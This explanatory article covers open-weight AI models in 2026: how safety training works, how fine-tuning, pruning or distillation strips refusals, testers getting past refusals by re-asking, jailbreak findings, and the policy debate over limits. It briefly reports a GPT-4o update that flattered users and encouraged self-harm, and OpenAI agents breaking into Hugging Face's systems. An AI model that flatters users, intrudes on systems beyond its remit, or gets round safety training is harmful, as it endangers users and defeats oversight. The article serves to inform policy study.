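# Open-weight AI models without safety training: how far they trail the frontier, and how governments respond

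## What an open-weight release is and what safety training does

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A closed model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and people use it through an app or a programming interface.

Most developers train their chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Makers of open-weight models put very different amounts of effort into this, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Open-weight models have also become good. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. That lag equals 8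 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Governments in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain now have to decide whether such releases need limits.

### Weights, and why "open-weight" is not "open-source"

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program combines the weights with the text so far to work out what should come next. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights' values. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

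Few people can run a model of that size on their own equipment. Even the most compressed version of Amazon's Ergo, less than half as large, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Renting access avoids much of this problem. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison counted seven companies already selling access to it through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Many other open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop.

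The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than downloadable weights for an AI system to count as open source. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Open-weight developers often keep the data, code and methods private (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*), and many attach conditions to use. Two models, Moonshot's K3 and Amazon's Ergo, have conditions that conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and whose revenue, including that of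 its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Ergo's users may modify and redistribute it but must follow Amazon's acceptable use policy (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

The press uses "open source" and "open weight" interchangeably. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) described K3 as open-source under a modified MIT licence (MIT is a short, very permissive software licence). Willison, who quotes the licence, found that it was no longer called "modified MIT" and that Moonshot's own materials consistently use "open weight".

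Licence terms probably matter less for safety than possession of the weights. The terms bind companies with something to lose but will not stop a person who already intends a crime. The unreleased training data matter more than the licence, because without them outsiders cannot check what hazardous material went into a model.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with trillions of words and word fragments, called tokens. The developer gives the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The developer then slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is smaller when the network gives a higher probability to each token xₜ based on the ones before it.

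The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question about picking locks, it may produce an answer or more questions about locks, since web pages contain both. Its developers have not yet trained it to refuse anything, but it already contains most of the knowledge it will ever have, including hazardous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this last point from several earlier experiments.

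Turning a base model into an assistant takes a second phase, post-training, which usually has two parts:

- The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations, so that it learns to answer when someone asks. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal.
- The model then writes many answers of its own. People, other models or automatic tests score them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Here the developer rewards refusals of dangerous requests and, if it is careful, penalises refusals of harmless ones.

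Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses the same methods that teach a model to write tidy code or keep a friendly tone. It mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, which is one reason a little more training can often reverse it.

Post-training also accounts for a growing share of what models can do. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits all the gains to post-training, SemiAnalysis reports. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. So several models can share one base model, and they won't necessarily refuse the same requests.

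A developer can also intervene earlier by keeping hazardous text out of the training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot took this approach with K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related material from the training corpus and from the practice environments for reinforcement learning. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. No outsider has verified those figures, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's finished weights, so the filtering presumably didn't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking.

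### The safeguards a developer gives up

Refusal training and data filtering are model-level safeguards. Their effects are in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. Closed services add system-level safeguards, which the host runs around the model. Each request comes from an account, often linked to a payment method. One classifier (a smaller model trained to spot a category of content) may scan the request, and another may scan the answer. The host also keeps logs, looks for suspicious patterns across weeks of use, and can ban the customer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of layering defence-in-depth. It limits the damage when any single safeguard fails.

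Publishing the weights removes the outer layers.

| Safeguard | On a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer logs use and looks for signs of abuse | Copies run on private machines that report to nobody |
| Classifiers | Filters block harmful requests and answers | The developer can supply filters, and users can switch them off |
| Account bans | The developer can check customers and cut off abusers | A private copy has no account to close |
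| Updates | A fix reaches every user at once | Holders of the old version can keep it |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes the model offline | Deleting the download page leaves existing copies in place |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI published that August, the company could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

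A commercial host can rebuild some of the safeguards around an open-weight model, but customers who dislike them can take the weights elsewhere. Hosts also may not want to monitor closely for abuse. Amazon advertises that it stores neither prompts nor outputs when customers run Ergo on its cloud service, which suits companies with confidential data but leaves no record to check for abuse later.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. It also lists permanence among the benefits of open release, because a business or laboratory can build on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

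### How a model without safety training comes about

Some developers publish the base model as it is. GPT-2 and Meta's first LLaMA were base models, and Meta released a base version of Llama 3.1 405B alongside the chat version. One reason to do this is that researchers and companies often want to start their own training from a base model. A base model is awkward to use directly because the user has to write the opening of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. Fine-tuning it on a modest set of example conversations that contain no refusals produces an assistant that was never taught to decline requests.

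Other developers release a finished assistant with thin safety training. Safeguards barely interfered when AISI ran its hacking exercises on recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code), but the testers got past this by asking again. Hacking exercises are a weak test of refusal, though, because defenders do the same work as attackers and a developer may have chosen to allow it. A model that helps with hacking might still refuse a question about nerve agents.

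Some models lose their safety training after release because other people modify them. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Pruning parts of the network can have the same effect, as can distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

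A legislator would have to treat these cases differently. A safety-training requirement would improve releases that had little safety training, but it would affect base models only if it also restricted their publication. It would do little about altered copies, because many people make them, in many jurisdictions, and most have no connection to the original developer. The platforms that host downloads seem a more natural place to control them, but Casper and colleagues find that even Hugging Face, the largest, can struggle to identify models that break its rules.

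### From GPT-2 to Amazon Ergo

The argument over releasing models is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released successively larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and copies have circulated ever since. That September the French start-up Mistral AI published Mistral 7B for anyone to use, along with a chat version that the company said had no moderation mechanism.

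In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed systems of the day. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, followed in January 2025 under an MIT licence. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

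The 2026 releases are much larger. Z.ai gave paying subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights three days later under an MIT licence (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own Chinese-made chips (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

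Z.ai and Moonshot both offered their models as a service before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staging because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are out. A developer can learn very little in three days, however, and OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2 in stages.

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese company. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, and Ergo, the top American open-weight model, scored 323. The frontier was 368, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, counting here only models available to the public. In Amazon's own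 tests, Ergo did better than K3.1 Pro on the company's internal software tasks but worse on most public benchmarks. Amazon's comparison also includes open-weight models from Z.ai, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral, so Chinese companies are not the only ones in the field.

Use of open-weight models has also grown quickly. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many different models. Gillin reports that the open-weight share of the gateway's traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures cover only one gateway's customers, not the whole market.

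### What should follow from irreversibility

Hardly anyone disputes that a developer cannot recall published weights, but people disagree about what should follow. Those who favour limits argue that developers cannot release a model, monitor it and fix its faults later, as they would with an ordinary product, so they should test models before release and keep some closed. Those who favour open release answer that permanence is a large part of why it is valuable, and that models should be judged on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

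Others take positions in between. AISI treats the lag behind closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes combining stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and agreed thresholds for open release. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever a closed developer advances the frontier, and Moonshot decides for itself whether it has kept to it.

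Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof when nobody can undo a release. The developer might have to show first that the release is safe enough, or opponents might have to show that it would add to the harm already possible.

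## The case for limits on the most capable open-weight models

Most of the people who want limits would apply them only to the few models capable enough to help someone do serious damage. In a post that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The argument for limiting the dangerous ones has four premises:

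1. Capability spreads within months. Open-weight models will soon be able to do whatever the best closed models can do today.
2. Safeguards do not last once the weights are public.
3. Release is permanent.
4. Some skills let a few people do great harm, faster than anyone can defend against it.

If all four are true, nobody should publish the weights of a model above some threshold of danger, whichever country the developer is in.

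### Why its holders believe the premises

Supporters of limits can point to AISI, which put open models' lag in hacking skill at four to seven months in mid-2026, as evidence of how quickly capabilities spread. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called today's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said the same capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open models beyond any government's control within 18 months. He also expects danger from the big laboratories' future closed models.

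Amodei suggests that distillation helps explain the short lag. It takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so a developer with few chips can stay close behind a rival by training on its outputs. He thinks this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

Government testers support the advocates' case on safeguards. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But it added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. In tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons), according to The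 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Advocates of limits respond that xAI and Google can patch these. By contrast, Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

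The loss of control affects policy as well as individual developers. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that most ideas about AI safety and policy assume that a few companies run the powerful models. Governments can then regulate through those companies, for instance by requiring them to use classifiers or check customers' identities. Publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 removes that point of control. Clark also expects open release to bring a vast range of benefits, including a boom in entrepreneurship.

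The premise about great harm rests mainly on biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, he says, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines. He presents this as a worry that testing should examine, not as an established fact.

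Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, makes a similar point about hacking, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He was replying to Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Delangue says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The hospital example shows why equal access might favour attackers, but not how much open weights add to the threat, because the hospital would be just as slow against a gang using a jailbroken closed model.

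### Dangerous models and Chinese models

A different argument for limits concerns where a model comes from. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that Chinese models threaten American security and industry. Its author used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department and also wrote a report on these models for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Weak safeguards are one of the complaints: a DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But several of the complaints would stand even if a Chinese model refused every harmful request:

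- A Chinese model repeats Communist Party positions even on an American server. It may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled. The Just Security author says CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model.
- The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the party considers sensitive.
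- Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers among American firms. The author also says that Chinese companies build them with smuggled chips and by distilling American models.
- Other countries may come to depend on Chinese systems. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Emily Weinstein of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns of a "Huawei model on steroids". China often offers the underlying infrastructure along with the models, free or at much lower cost, and it may not work with American systems.

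The Just Security article acknowledges that open weights ease some of these concerns, since users can inspect the model, retrain it and run it entirely on American hardware, so that no data flows to China. But it considers this insufficient, given how complex the models are. The complaints vary in strength. CrowdStrike's result concerns one early model and prompts that few programmers would write. Dependence is a more serious worry for chips and cloud services than for weights, because Beijing cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

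The two grounds lead to different rules. A danger threshold would apply to Amazon's Ergo as much as to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not to a weak Chinese model. A rule based on origin would cover even the weak Chinese model and exempt Ergo regardless of its capabilities.

Amodei treats misuse and authoritarian power as separate risks. For misuse, he writes, it does not matter whether an open-weight model comes from China or elsewhere. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That risk has little to do with open release, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

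Politicians have been less careful. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models at the time.

### Remedies, from testing to bans

The proposals differ in how much they would restrict, and some could operate together. Roughly from the mildest to the most severe, they are:

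- Publish test results. The Just Security author wants CAISI to assess Chinese models promptly and in public. It tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release, but the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months. About $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, could also write voluntary guidelines, which cloud companies and then federal buyers might adopt. Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information took this route and is now a contractual condition for defence contractors.
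- Stage the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep a permanent registration requirement for their most capable hacking models.
- Require a test before release. Amodei supports this for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has also called for it, report Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.
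- Restrict the inputs. Tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights.
- Restrict business use. The Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese services. It prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky's products in 2024 because Russian law compelled cooperation with the intelligence services. In 2025 it restricted a whole category, technology for connected vehicles from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.
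- Ban named models. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that the White House preferred this to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

The most detailed published plan for required testing is Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the US government, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and other dangerous capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Other models, such as those from start-ups and universities,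 would be exempt.

He writes that the framework "could apply" to frontier models from any country, open or closed, but he says little about open weights in particular. Under the plan, developers are supposed to help the standards body fix critical flaws found after release, but an open-weight developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Tests of an open-weight model would therefore have to catch much more before release, including what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it.

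Hardly anyone in this debate defends a total ban. Even the Just Security article, which supports restrictions on Chinese models, says, "Neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks will serve American interests." It argues that a rushed ban would fail because it could not recall downloaded weights and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

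### What Anthropic wants

Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw open-weight models. Amodei replied in the July post that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He opposes barring American businesses from using them. He writes that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition without reducing misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing.

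Anthropic's statements about risk have not been entirely consistent. Amodei writes that people should test whether open models are riskier rather than decide in advance. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as one possible way to make open weights safer. Yet according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", which would settle the question without testing.

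Mandatory testing could also restrict open release more than the word "targeted" suggests. Axios reports that Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. If that agency tested open-weight models after modifying them as an attacker would, and no known safeguard survived, every open-weight model with a dangerous skill would fail. A closed model with the same skill might pass because its host can filter requests. The rule would treat open and closed models alike on paper but still keep the most capable models closed. This would amount to a ban on some open-weight models, which is the right result for someone who accepts all four premises.

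### Commercial interests

Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a related point about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal for an international body to certify AI companies. The big laboratories already have the lawyers and security teams certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Amodei and Hassabis try to avoid this problem by exempting less capable models, but this does not help a small company whose open-weight model reaches the frontier.

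Open-weight models put price pressure on closed ones. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed an industry letter that month opposing curbs on open weights. A later Times account, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, says that both companies cited national security and were planning to sell shares to the public. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. In his post, Amodei denies that Anthropic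 sought a ban and that he aims to protect American companies from competition. His denials are consistent with the report, because a company can lobby for restrictions short of a ban, and he argues in the same post for measures that would hold back Chinese developers.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's motives are not purely commercial. The Decoder notes that Amodei's warnings about his own company's models helped prompt American restrictions on them. An export-control order froze those models overnight in June 2026, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Opponents of limits also have money at stake, since Microsoft and Google, which both backed the letter, sell access to open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute to the Times as a "cage fight" that is mostly about money and market power.

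None of this makes the premises true or false. AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, measured the lag and found that self-hosted safeguards can fail. The claim that attackers will gain more than defenders deserves more suspicion because it rests much more on the judgment of interested parties.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The case for a danger threshold depends on some of its four premises more than others. If open-weight developers fell years behind the frontier, a threshold would rarely affect anyone and would be less urgent, but the reasoning would still hold. A very short lag is a bigger problem for advocates, because if several developers can reach a dangerous capability within months of each other, stopping one only delays the release until another publishes. Rapid spread therefore makes limits more urgent, but it also makes limits set by a single country less useful.

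If developers could build refusals that survived retraining, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights altogether, the sensible limit would be to allow publication only with that protection. The permanence of a release matters more for some capabilities than for others. Help with exploiting today's software probably loses value as companies fix the flaws, whereas help with making a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer.

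The conclusion depends most on the premise about great harm. That premise fails if defenders gain as much as attackers from wide access, or if attackers mainly lack laboratory skills and materials that a model cannot supply. It could easily be true for biology and false for hacking, so a single threshold for both would make little sense. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but tests can settle only part of them. They can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but not how quickly hospitals will install the fixes.

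The argument also assumes that attackers could not do the same harm with closed models or existing tools, and that a rule would bind the developers of the most capable open-weight models. Its proponents often leave these assumptions unstated. Hassabis's requirement would apply to deployment in the American market, but a criminal abroad could use a model that was never deployed there. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Without Chinese cooperation, Moonshot could skip the test, give up its American customers and publish the weights anyway.

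The case against Chinese models as such does not depend on any of the four premises. It would fail if retraining removed the propaganda and the insecure code, or if American developers offered open-weight models that were as good and as cheap. Ergo is already close to K3.1 Pro on the index Raschka used. Better American models would win back customers without any ban, but they would not reduce the risk of misuse if they had open weights and dangerous capabilities.

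## The case for open release

Many supporters of open release value its permanence, because no supplier or government can take a model away from the people who have built on it. They think limits on release would do more harm than advocates of those limits admit, mainly to small companies, researchers and countries with no frontier laboratory of their own.

### What people do with the weights

A company that runs a model on its own machines sends no prompts or documents to a vendor. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Amazon built Ergo for businesses that want this. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the accounting firm EY and the finance company Ramp are tuning Nvidia's open models to handle financial documents. Local models also reach places that commercial services neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source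 AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

Open-weight models also cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Any firm with enough chips can host public weights, and some models had more than 20 hosts competing on price. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

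But the price of using a model is only part of the cost. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found in a developer survey that these models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure and computing.

Researchers also need the weights to study how a model works, because a closed model shows them only the text that goes in and comes out. With the weights, they can trace what happens inside the network, alter part of it, or retrain it and compare the results. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment on an identical copy years later, even if the developer no longer offers the model. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists this reproducibility among the practical advantages of openness.

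### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement of the case is an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds. The signers make four main arguments:

- Organisations can match the model to the job, paying frontier prices only for problems that need a frontier model.
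- Public weights create competition among developers, and also among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications.
- Customers keep control of their data and of whatever they build, and no single provider can lock them in.
- Openness may itself improve safety. Closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. More people can find and fix the faults of an open model.

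They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first listed 25 signers, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Constantin noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Altman said the same day that he was "glad to see this", according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026), and OpenAI signed within days. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signers. Google and Amazon have also signed, but Anthropic has not.

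Most of the best-known signers have money at stake. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware on which companies run their own models, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent it out. Venture capital firms invest in start-ups that would have to pay more for closed models if cheap open ones disappeared. Some interests also appear on the list twice. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they founded, which was among the first 25 signers.

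Two days earlier, more than 200 start-ups had written as the Little Tech Association to the White House science adviser and the Commerce Secretary to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They argued that cutting off foreign models would weaken American start-ups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly. These start-ups buy AI rather than sell chips or cloud services, so their letter is better evidence that customers value open weights.

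The safety argument in the Microsoft letter relies on a comparison with open-source software, where many people can read the code and spot mistakes. Huxiu objects that nobody can read billions of numbers line by line, so the signers have shown only that people can test open-weight models. Testing is still valuable, because people who hold the weights can probe a model without needing permission, going through a host's filter or risking their account. But a programmer who finds a software bug can usually correct the faulty lines, while someone who finds a jailbreak may have no equally precise fix.

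### If American companies hold back

Supporters also argue that if American developers keep their models closed, countries and companies that want downloadable models will use Chinese ones instead.

Developers in countries allied or partnered with the United States already build on Chinese open models. The Japanese government's AI programme partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, which launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is another government-funded Japanese model, from the laboratory Abeja.

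For much of 2026, no American open model was close in size to the largest Chinese ones. In five of the seven months covered by a Hugging Face count, the largest new American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The largest new Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to quality, but Amazon saw the same gap. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chips division, said the company released Ergo because there was "a miss in the market", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

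Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) concludes that American rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. This is a good argument against a rule that binds only American developers, but a much weaker one against a rule that China also adopts. It also does not show that any particular model is safe to publish.

Chinese companies may stop releasing open models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that if governments consider models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 risky, China will not want them to be open. Rakuten could then keep its copy of DeepSeek V3 but might never get a successor. Supporters of openness see this as another reason for American companies to publish their models.

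### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, DW reports. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it considered narrow, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Around the same time, according to Dawn, OpenAI accepted that each customer for GPT-5.6, then its latest model, would need government approval.

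Anthropic later negotiated the models' return, but its customers had learned that they could lose a closed model within hours through no fault of their own. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and no such order could have switched off a downloaded copy. A company that rents GLM-5.2 from a host could lose access more easily, but it can move to another host with the same weights.

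It is harder to show that the withdrawal increased demand for open weights. Dawn reports more interest in them and notes that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. But most of that period came before the order. The Decoder reports that Chinese models had taken more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% the year before.

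Price explains the shift better. Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had capped employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, citing the Financial Times. The order probably gave companies a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, but many were already moving to one to save money.

### How widely people use them

Chinese models look dominant in OpenRouter's figures. Models from Chinese laboratories produced 75% of its tokens over two weeks in late 2026, and American ones produced 17%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing CNBC. Chinese models accounted for about 60% of American companies' token usage on OpenRouter in July, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

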